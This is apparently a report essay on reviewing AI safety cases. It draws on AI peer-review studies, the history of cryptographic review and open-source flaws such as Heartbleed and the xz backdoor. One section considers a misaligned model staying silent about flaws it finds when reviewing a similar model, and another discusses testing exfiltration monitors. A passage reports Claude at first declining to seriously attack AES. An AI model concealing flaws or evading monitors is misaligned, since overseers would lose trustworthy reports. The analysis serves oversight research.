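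In 37 comments, a scientist objected that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper included seven lines and an equation correcting it. Kim and colleagues attribute these mistakes to long material, which models summarise when they run out of room, losing details. A safety case with hundreds of pages of test records would make the same mistake likely.

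More often, in 54 comments, the scientists complained that a model did not know what was normal in their field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the point irrelevant, since the CERN laboratory keeps such material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. That may be a fair answer in physics. But in AI safety, one of the most important objections a reviewer can raise is that outsiders can't check the evidence, and a specialist who is used to the secrecy may no longer think to raise it. A model that doesn't know the field's norms can sometimes notice a problem that its experts have learned to overlook.

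The models did best at laborious work, such as checking statistical assumptions, comparing sections of a paper and reading code. GPT-5.2, for example, found that a quantum physics paper described its central method differently in the text and in the algorithm. No other reviewer had compared the two. The expert was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly, because it takes too long. Safety cases also contain a lot of material that is laborious to check, such as monitoring logs and test transcripts, and a human reviewer with a few weeks can only sample it.

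### Three models, fewer than three opinions

Kim and colleagues also found that a single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, while another human raised 26%. By this measure, replacing one person on a panel with one model hardly changes what the panel covers. About a quarter of the models' criticisms appeared in no human review of the paper, and 82% of those were correct.

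The models' criticisms resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. Across all pairings of one model's criticisms with another's, about 21% made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the models made about four points each and the humans nearly nine, and short lists of the biggest problems are more likely to match. After a rough adjustment for length, a typical AI criticism had about 0.9 counterparts in another model's review, still three times the roughly 0.3 that a typical human criticism had in another person's.

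Adding models therefore helped less than adding independent reviewers would have. Three independent reviewers who each covered 27% of a person's points would together cover 61%, but the three models covered 46%. Though part of the shortfall would occur with human reviewers too, because some points are harder to think of than others, the models repeated each other enough that the scientists complained about it in 28 comments. The three models came from competing companies, so using a rival company's model doesn't guarantee a fresh view. However, all three had the same instructions, rather than separate assignments like those Porter and colleagues gave their students.

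The three models commented on 83% of the places in a paper that humans had criticised, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. Tan (2026), in *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, found nearly the same gap in a much smaller test. Tan compared 52 comments that a commercial AI reviewing tool had made on four papers with comments on the same papers from a second system, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In its most thorough mode, the second system made 247 comments. It commented at or near 87% of the places the commercial tool had flagged, but raised the same issue only 44% of the time. When the same model reviewed each paper in a single step, without any special procedure, it made 23 comments in total. These fell at or near 23% of the flagged places, but none raised the same issue.

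A developer who records only that an AI reviewer "covered" a section could be misled, because the model may have commented on the right paragraph but criticized something other than the error in it.

The number of comments also matters. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from 78 of the papers, in which an AI judge checks how many of the humans' best criticisms a reviewing system also makes. GPT-5.4 made 27% of them when it could raise five points. In a reviewing service that allowed it fifteen, it made 42%, and about 95% of its criticisms still met the standard for being correct, significant and well supported. Another service, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote almost 19 comments per paper and made 41% of the humans' criticisms, but only 58% of its comments met the standard, which leaves about eight per paper that fell short and that somebody still has to read. Like Tan's test, this benchmark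 uses earlier reviewers' findings as its answer key, so an AI gets no credit for finding an error that those reviewers missed.

### AI reviews at conferences

Conferences have tried AI reviewers on more papers than any experiment with paid scientists could cover. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of its 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation, according to the organisers of the Alignment Journal, who surveyed such trials before planning their own tools. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and took under a day. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest leads was in detecting technical errors.

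Of the reviewers, 47% said that the AI had caught problems people would struggle to catch, and 49% said that it had missed things people would have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their evaluation. The AI reviews were often too long and focused on minor points, and they were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important. These are opinions about usefulness, and they leave out any errors that both the reviewer and the AI missed.

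At the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, for example where a comment was vague or the paper already answered it. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Such suggestions might have lengthened a report like Greenhalgh's three-flaw letter.

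The Alignment Journal's organisers expect to show reviewers an AI report only after the reviewers have submitted their own. They accept that this may waste some time but want to keep reviewers from anchoring on the first report they read. Porter's results support this plan, since a group benefits most from what its members find separately. The plan would also let the journal measure how much the AI's findings overlap with the reviewers'.

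### When a model reviews a similar model

A developer has good reasons to let its own models review its safety cases. The models can read the unredacted version without a confidentiality agreement, and they can go through every test record in an afternoon. That would remove the limits on access and time, which are two of the main limits on restricted review. But the reviewing model may be closely related to the system under review, and perhaps to the system that helped write the case.

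The first difficulty is that models tend to miss the same things. If a model drafting a safety case omits a route to harm, a similar model reviewing the case is likely to miss it too, and the two will appear to confirm each other. Kim and colleagues measured this overlap among models from different companies. It could be even greater between two copies of one model, or between a model and its direct successor.

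The second difficulty is that a misaligned model might keep quiet about a flaw it had found, which would look exactly like failing to notice it. Human reviewers of medical papers don't raise this concern, but a safety case may exist because the developer is unsure whether its models are trustworthy. Planting errors in a safety case and counting how many the model reports would measure its ability and honesty together, but only if it couldn't tell the planted errors from real ones. METR raised the same problem about Anthropic's safety tests.

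A developer can use such a reviewer to add to the list of flaws without trusting it, because an engineer can check a reported flaw, such as a server that the monitor does not cover. There is no comparable way to check a report that the case is sound, so a clean report should count for little until people or quite different systems have searched the same section.

### Errors that nobody would think to plant

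An experimenter can only plant errors that somebody already understands. Most of these are in one place, such as a biased method of randomisation or an unsafe line of code, so a reviewer can point to the error and explain it. A reviewer cannot do this with a hazard that the document leaves out, such as the weakened software in the file-smuggling case.

Detection rates for planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers would find such omissions. BMJ reviewers had trouble with errors that concerned the context of a study, and the security reviewers struggled when they saw no familiar attack. Both groups faced a milder version of the same problem, since they had to think of something that was not in the document.

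Experimenters could get closer by planting omissions. They could take a safety case that covers ten hazards, delete two of them along with every reference to them, and count how many reviewers ask about the gap. They could compare three review formats directly by giving the same altered document to a panel, to outsiders with access to the test records, and to a large group of public readers. Giving it to AI reviewers and the people who train them would show whether both miss the same omissions. However, someone had already thought of the two deleted hazards, so reviewers might notice that those are missing but still overlook an eleventh that nobody had listed.

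## Cryptography: designs reviewed in secret, by panels and in the open

Cryptography has a long record of errors that nobody planted. Reviewers accept a cipher and sometimes somebody breaks it years later, so the approval and the discovery of the flaw both have dates. A cipher also has to withstand clever opponents who look for its weakest point, as an AI safety design may have to. A few designs went through more than one format of review. This makes the field the nearest thing to a natural comparison of the formats, although later reviewers usually knew more than earlier ones.

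In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key, the secret value that its users choose. Most cryptographers still follow this rule. Users can quickly replace a stolen key, but they can't easily replace a design once manufacturers have built it into thousands of machines. Kerckhoffs's principle allows designers to keep a design secret, but it implies that they should have some reason other than protecting the messages.

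### Five experts and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. The chip used a secret cipher called Skipjack, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). At the start of each call it sent a "law enforcement access field", or LEAF, containing an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of what the police needed to decrypt the copy.

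Many cryptographers saw no reason to trust a cipher they couldn't examine, so the President promised to let respected outside experts inspect it and report publicly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, invited eleven people. Reviewers had to obtain security clearances and keep the cipher's workings secret, and six of the eleven declined. Of the five who accepted, one was already working on an AT&T telephone that used the chip.

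The panel met for three days in June and three in July, and its members worked on separate tasks in between. Skipjack's designer explained every feature to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how the agency had tried to break the cipher. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) acknowledged in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would have taken many person-years. The panel therefore mainly reviewed the NSA's own process, in which dozens of people had attacked the cipher, many for at least a year. It also ran some tests of its own on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff.

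On 28 July the panel published three conclusions. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying them all cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993. The panel also saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut. Its third conclusion was that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy, which is what Kerckhoffs's test requires.

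Readers could check the report's arithmetic but little else. When a civil-liberties group asked NIST for the records behind the evaluation, NIST could provide only the invitation letter. Any other records were at the NSA.

### The flaw outside the cipher

The panel knew that a secure cipher would not by itself make the whole system secure. It had extended its review to the LEAF, the escrow agencies and the chip's resistance to tampering, but parts of the system were still under design in July 1993, so it left them for a later final report.

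Nine months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a weakness in one of those parts. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that most critics of Clipper asked either political questions or technical ones that only classified documents could answer. The NSA had given him a sample device and agreed to let him publish what he learned from it. He therefore chose a question that the hardware could help answer: what stops someone from using the cipher without sending a LEAF that the police can use?

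*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that users could get around the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which was meant to let police recover the encryption key. A receiving chip accepted any LEAF that passed a 16-bit check, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could have a computer try forgeries until one passed. The user would then have the full strength of the Skipjack cipher, while the police received a useless key.

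One of the panel's reasons for keeping Skipjack secret was that anyone who knew the cipher could build devices that worked with official ones but left out a proper LEAF. Blaze showed how to do this without knowing the cipher, so keeping it secret did not prevent such devices.

In its reply, NIST (1994) maintained that the system had met its basic design objective. According to a copy posted as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat the access feature if they took enough time and trouble. If so, insiders had found the weakness and judged it tolerable, and the public learned of it only because an outsider found it again. That judgment was questionable, since the people most willing to take the trouble would include some of those whose calls the police most wanted to hear.

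Like a restricted reviewer, Blaze had hardware that the public could not easily get and a briefing from the designers, but he had no duty to keep his findings to himself. He also chose his own question, while the panel's members chose tasks only within a review of the cipher that the President had ordered.

### Skipjack in the open

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. A day later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), who worked at two Israeli research institutes, circulated their first observations on the cipher. They followed these with *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* on 30 June. By 2 July, they could break a version that lacked only three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are basic steps for mixing bits. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) describes the attack, which took about a million steps.

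Skipjack encrypts a message in 32 rounds, and cryptographers test such a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, journal version 2005) describes a way to break 31 rounds faster than by trying every key. No such attack on all 32 rounds is known. A researcher claimed to have found one in 2002, but in 2009 co-wrote a paper accepting that none was known.

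The panel's verdict on the cipher has therefore held up. The period covered by its forecast about trying every key has not yet ended. A purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days in July 1998, and by the panel's arithmetic a similar search for a Skipjack key would not cost as little until 2034. But "no significant risk" gave readers no idea that a shortcut attack might be only one round short of breaking the full cipher. The open analysts gave people a much better idea of how far to rely on the panel's conclusion.

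This comparison favours the open analysts somewhat. They had five more years of published research to draw on and no deadline, and their best attack used a new technique that the panel could not have looked up in 1993. Two of them, Biham and Shamir, had also been the first to publish differential cryptanalysis, one of the attacks the panel had checked for. The first notes had five authors, as did the panel's report, but publishing the cipher changed who the five were and what they did. They spent their time trying to break the cipher rather than examining the NSA's account of its own attempts.

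### Competitions between designers

In 1997 NIST began an open competition to replace DES. In 1998 it accepted 15 designs from around the world, published them all and invited cryptographers to attack them. They found a weakness in one entry, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and chose the Belgian design Rijndael in 2000. It adopted Rijndael in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects much of the world's data.

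The competition gave entrants a reason to check each other's ciphers. They could all judge rival designs, stood to gain from breaking them, and could publish their attacks as papers. Readers of a public safety case have no comparable reward. Companies offer a related incentive when they pay for reports of software bugs.

NIST used the same format to find post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by a large quantum computer. It collected designs in 2017 and held six public conferences on them between 2018 and 2025 (NIST, *Workshops and Timeline*, 2017). Fifteen designs remained in July 2020 after two rounds of scrutiny, and two of those failed badly in 2022.

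Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005, was one of the finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, showed that a laptop could recover a key in about a weekend at Rainbow's lowest proposed security level. Its designers could have made the keys larger, but this would have made an already bulky scheme less attractive, and NIST dropped it.

SIKE, a way for two computers to agree on a key, lasted a few months longer. The idea behind it had been public for eleven years when NIST advanced it to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that broke its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

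SIKE's users hide a path between elliptic curves, and most of the people who had analysed the scheme were experts on such curves. Castryck and Decru attacked it by combining pairs of curves into two-dimensional objects and applying a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Finding the attack required knowledge of this part of algebraic geometry and an understanding of the extra information that SIKE's users had to make public. Cryptographers had worried about that information for years and had used it to attack altered versions of the scheme, but few of them knew the mathematics needed to exploit it against SIKE itself.

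This closely resembles a shared blind spot, and more reviewers of the usual kind might not have helped. Open publication eventually helped because the two people with the right combination of knowledge could examine the design without being invited. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a similar attack at about the same time, which suggests that the necessary knowledge had by then spread to several groups.

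The two failures also give a rough lower limit on what open review misses. Of the 15 designs that had survived about two and a half years of public attack, at least 2 (13%) had a weakness that ended their candidacy within the next two years. The true share may be higher, since other weaknesses may still be undiscovered. The contest still served its purpose, because neither design had become a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, but always together with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. NIST finalised the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024).

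### An AI reviewer after two rounds

HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST contest for additional signature schemes, had reached the third round after two years of open expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, guided by a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

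Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics, but they had not established whether this could be done. As with SIKE, reviewers had identified where to look for an attack. In the successful run, one AI agent dismissed the idea as infeasible and a second made it work, so a second attempt helped even though both agents were copies of the same model.

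The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as large for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. A company newsletter by qtonicquantum, *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public. They had received the attack privately in June, which gave them weeks to check it.

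The same project shows how a design's reputation can discourage reviewers. When the researchers first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, it would not seriously try, saying that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. After they told it to look for new ideas, it made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher has ten rounds and remains secure.

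Checking the new results took longer than finding them. Claude took a week to discover the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

### Warnings without consequences

Public review can find a flaw without protecting anyone from it. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate the random numbers that keys depend on. Researchers had already reported statistical defects in one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the more serious problem that whoever had chosen two of its constants could hold a secret number that would let them predict its output.

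NIST left the method in the standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a widely used software library. This changed only after newspapers reported in September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later removed it. Open reviewers had found the danger in about fourteen months, but the responsible organisations took another six years to act. Nobody had to answer the reviewers' warning, whereas OpenAI's training team has to respond to the dissent report on its safety case.

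The ciphers in the radio standard TETRA went without public review for much longer. Police and other emergency services in many countries have used TETRA since the 1990s, and the European standards body ETSI showed the ciphers only to parties who agreed to keep them secret. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue announced that they had extracted the ciphers from a radio. One of them, TEA1, nominally used an 80-bit key but reduced it internally to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer could find the key in about a minute.

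ETSI attributed the limit to export controls, so TEA1's designers knew about it, but many of the people who relied on the cipher did not. Skipjack was sound, but it also had an 80-bit key and a secret design, so a buyer who knew only the key length and that the design was secret could not have told the two ciphers apart. A panel with the access that Brickell and colleagues had would probably have quickly noticed the shortened key, which was plain in the design. The panel's confidentiality terms would have determined whether its members could tell the buyers.

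### Two quick checks of claimed attacks

Cryptographers also have to review claims that a system is broken. On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Most of NIST's new standards rely on such problems being hard. Even if Chen's algorithm had been correct, it would not have broken those standards, but someone might have extended it to do so.

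Eight days later Chen added a note to the paper. Hongxun Wu, a doctoral student, and Thomas Vidick, a specialist in quantum computing, had independently found an error in the ninth step, and Chen could not repair it. Two people finding the same error separately suggests that readers with the right training had a good chance of spotting it.

Alarm probably explains much of the speed. Experts around the world had a reason to read the paper that week because it threatened systems they were building or recommending. They would not have that reason to read a document concluding that everything is fine.

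In November 2026 a panel assessed a similar claim from Anthropic, whose unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum attack on lattice problems. Anthropic gave drafts to several independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The cryptographers' group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), became public on about 29 November and issued its verdict on 30 November, as Anthropic released the papers. CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that an Anthropic employee announced the group but said it was independent of the company. At that point CIRG's website did not explain how the group would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

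The main proofs came in a form that a computer could check, so the panel could concentrate on what they meant for systems in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack came nowhere near breaking the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack matters because, if designers enlarged each structured component of these systems, the computation needed for an attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The two standards instead gain strength by using more components of a fixed size.

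CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon but did not predict whether the improvements would threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest practical security level, and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Combining schemes in this way would also have protected users of SIKE.

Other experts agreed with the verdict. Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concluded the next day that the attack did not break lattice cryptography. Two days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. These opinions are not fully independent, because the later reviewers could have read CIRG's assessment first.

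One member of the panel, Vadim Lyubashevsky, had helped design both standards, so he knows them about as well as anyone but also has a stake in their reputation. Still, the group's recommendations don't read like a defence of existing work, since the group urged NIST to standardise more systems of different designs, even if they were less efficient.

Two weeks of confidentiality gave the panel time to work, but rumours spread in the meantime. According to Martin (2026), *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, people on social media falsely claimed that somebody had broken RSA, a much older and very widely used system. CIRG's request to AI companies would help with a different problem, which is telling whether a system has survived a serious attack or has not faced one. It asked them to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort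 they had spent on each.

### Old weaknesses in current systems

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, the US government had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

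The companies have not disclosed their methods or named the systems, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. But generations of cryptographers had been free to look for errors in this mathematics, with fame as the reward, and had evidently not published these weaknesses. A design that survives open review has resisted the people and tools that have attacked it so far. Its survival is weaker evidence that it would resist stronger ones, and the tools improved very quickly in 2026.

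### How far the comparison reaches

Cryptographers agree in advance on what counts as failure. A cipher has a flaw if someone can recover the key or read the message with less work than the designers claimed, and an attacker can often prove the flaw by doing so. Barrett's team, by contrast, had to invent its own threshold for severe harm before it could review DeepMind's safety case. A developer can dispute almost any objection to such a case by saying that its claim was narrower than the reviewer thought. NIST could answer Blaze in much this way because the purpose of the escrow system was open to interpretation, even though it was clear how his attack worked.

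A published cipher's specification also gives reviewers everything they need to attack the cipher, while a safety case refers to test records, monitoring systems and working practices that readers can't see. AES and SIKE therefore show what open review can do when reviewers can see everything relevant. Clipper is a better guide to AI safety designs because it combined mathematics, hardware, institutions and assumptions about how people would behave, and its important flaw was in how those parts worked together.

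Cryptographic designs can also be reviewed for longer than AI safety cases. AES has not changed since 2001, so each year of failed attacks adds to the evidence for it. Researchers took eleven years to find the flaw that broke SIKE. An AI safety case may apply for only a few months, and few outsiders could organise a review that quickly.

Some parts of an AI safety design are precise enough to review the way cryptographers review ciphers. A developer could state that its monitor catches at least 99% of attempts to send files out of a test network, publish the rules, and let outsiders try to beat it. The developer could also weaken the monitor step by step to learn how much margin it has, as analysts do when they remove rounds from a cipher. A successful attack would be strong evidence of a weakness in the monitor, but it would not show how the design handles dangers the monitor was never meant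 to catch.

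## What open readers find in published software and proofs

Cryptographers compete to break well-known ciphers because success can make them famous. Most public code and published proofs attract no such competition, so they better show what open review finds when nobody has organised it.

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for this kind of review in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay about the Linux operating system and a mail program he had developed in public to test the Linux method. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon understand almost any problem and find the fix obvious.

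The claim fits bugs that users run into. When a mail program loses messages, thousands of people notice, and each complaint helps to narrow down the cause. Ordinary users don't notice a security flaw, because it matters only when an attacker sends input that nobody else would send. Most flaws in a safety case are more like security flaws. For example, a system with an unmonitored route out of the network works normally until something uses that route.

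*Is open source security a myth* compared open and closed programs and found no significant difference in the disclosure of vulnerabilities or in how vendors patched them. Open and closed programs differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't prove that readers contribute nothing. But it is evidence against the idea that publication alone makes flaws easy to find.

### Two years of Heartbleed

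OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In 2011 a doctoral student wrote a new feature for it, the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still there. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. The new code did not check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive that byte along with whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

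One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the code containing the Heartbleed flaw, missed the problem and added the code to the library on 31 December 2011. The public learned of the flaw on 7 April 2014, after it had been in public code for more than 27 months. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric) reports that the flaw potentially exposed up to half of all popular sites with encrypted connections.

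Wheeler (2014) points out in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full-time. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations and got most of its income from contract work. Very few people had a reason to read the code, although it was public.

Both teams that found Heartbleed looked for security flaws professionally. Neel Mehta's team at Google discovered it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately on 2 April with a new extension to their fuzz-testing tool, which bombards a program with malformed input. Two discoveries within twelve days, after two years without a report, suggest that the flaw was not especially hard for a skilled person to find. A widely reported flaw in Apple's code for the same kind of encrypted connection may have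 prompted people to look that spring. The long delay was probably due more to how few people had searched than to the difficulty of finding the flaw.

Automated tools had not made up for the lack of readers. Heartbleed belonged to a well-known class of weakness and took only a few lines to fix, but the many tools that routinely scanned OpenSSL missed it. Wheeler explains that the code was too convoluted for most of them to analyze. One company's product could have traced data arriving from the network, but its makers had left that analysis off because it was too slow. A free tool, CQual++, found the flaw when somebody tried it after the news broke. Test coverage tools could not have helped, because they list existing lines of code that no test has run, and Heartbleed was caused by a missing line.

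Technology companies responded by funding two full-time OpenSSL developers, and Google set up Project Zero, a team paid to search for flaws in its own and other organisations' software. Even so, in January 2026 OpenSSL's developers fixed twelve vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. Most were minor, and some dated from the 1990s. A few months later Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code line by line.

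### The contributor who was the attacker

Heartbleed was an honest mistake, but the backdoor in xz Utils, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, was an attack on the reviewers.

One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control of the project. Collin had written openly about his poor mental health and lack of time. He gradually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard way of logging in to a computer remotely.

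Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like damaged test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where people normally read the code, so a volunteer could have read every script there without seeing it. Readers of a published safety case face a similar risk if the developer's system differs from the one described in the document.

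Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor about five weeks after its release. He was measuring the speed of a database and noticed that SSH logins were taking roughly half a second longer than they should. Public code helped him trace the cause, and he gave his warning before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the new release. But he wasn't reviewing xz, and he might have missed a backdoor that slowed logins less.

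The attackers succeeded for as long as they did because one tired person decided whom to trust. Open review of AI safety designs could have the same weakness if a few volunteers do most of the reading, since a patient newcomer could gain their trust or wear them down.

### More contributors, more readers, new readers

Counting a project's contributors is a poor way to estimate how well people have checked it. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared known vulnerabilities in the core of a Red Hat version of Linux with records of who had changed each file. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as other files. Their follow-up, *Strengthening the empirical analysis* (2010), found a similar pattern in three open-source products. Files that at least six developers had changed were at least four times as likely to contain a vulnerability.

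Neither study shows that extra people cause vulnerabilities. The files that many developers change are often the largest and most complicated, and security researchers may search them harder. Developers who change a file may also read only the part they need rather than review the whole file, and each change can add an error. Likewise, twenty teams could edit a safety case without anyone reading all of it.

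Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, give better evidence about people who are actually searching. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for two web browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for Chrome (roughly $1,160 each), and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 rewards for Firefox (roughly $3,000 each). The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities announced for Chrome and 24% of those announced for Firefox. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security researcher.

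SecurityWeek reported an estimate that bounties were two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. They look so cheap partly because companies pay only people who find flaws. A company never hears from those who search and find nothing, so it can't tell whether a hundred people searched or nobody did in a month without reports. The programmes also supplemented the work of the companies' own staff, who had removed many of the flaws before outsiders could find them.

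The typical recipient in either programme had received only one reward. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) suggests a reason. In the bounty programmes studied, a researcher's chance of finding another bug fell so quickly with each find that higher rewards could not make up for it. Researchers therefore had good reason to move to a newly launched programme, where the easy bugs had not yet been found. A company that wanted more discoveries did better by attracting new researchers than by keeping existing ones.

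Each person's knowledge and habits may make some flaws easy to see and others easy to miss, so the organiser of a restricted review could replace part of the team each time. But replacing everyone would be a mistake, because METR's knowledge of one Anthropic report helped it review the next.

### Three proofs and three kinds of review

A mathematical proof with one bad step may prove nothing, whereas a program with one bug usually still does most of its job. A safety argument is more like a proof in this respect.

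In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. The journal's editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees, and Wiles did not release it to anyone else who asked. One referee, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer reading his part line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he did not understand a step. Wiles could usually answer within a day or so, but in late August he could not explain one step because it did not work. He and his former student Richard Taylor did not find a way around the gap until September 1994.

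Katz had heard Wiles lecture on the argument earlier in 1993 without noticing anything wrong. His expertise had not changed by the summer, but he was now responsible for one section, had the full text, and could question an author who had to answer him. METR's written questions to Anthropic worked in much the same way.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for years. In 2003 the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations because they had run out of energy.

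This verdict was more useful than a plain acceptance because it showed readers where the checking had stopped. Hales responded by organising a project to check every step by computer, which finished in 2014.

The third proof was a manuscript of about 100 pages that Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent to several experts in August 2010. It claimed to show that P does not equal NP, which would mean that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but no method can find one quickly. The question carries a million-dollar prize, and the manuscript soon spread across the internet. Mathematicians and computer scientists, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, examined it in detail on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog and collected their objections on a shared website. Within about a week, few experts thought anyone could repair the proof.

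One of readers' most effective objections to Deolalikar's argument was that it would also have "proved" that some easy problems were hard. The argument relied on the way the solutions of a certain hard problem cluster together, and the solutions of those easy problems cluster in the same way. Readers could raise this objection without locating the bad step. Specialists in logic then identified particular errors, which confirmed that something had gone wrong. A reader of a safety case could try the same test by asking whether its argument would also have cleared a system known to be dangerous.

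The public readers were much faster than either group of referees, but they had an easier task. A reader can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but someone has to check everything before accepting it. Deolalikar's readers could stop after a week because they had found such an error, while Hales's referees could not safely stop while any part remained unchecked.

### 722 manuscripts at once

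On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. One error can invalidate several documents when they share a basis, as successive safety cases from one company often do.

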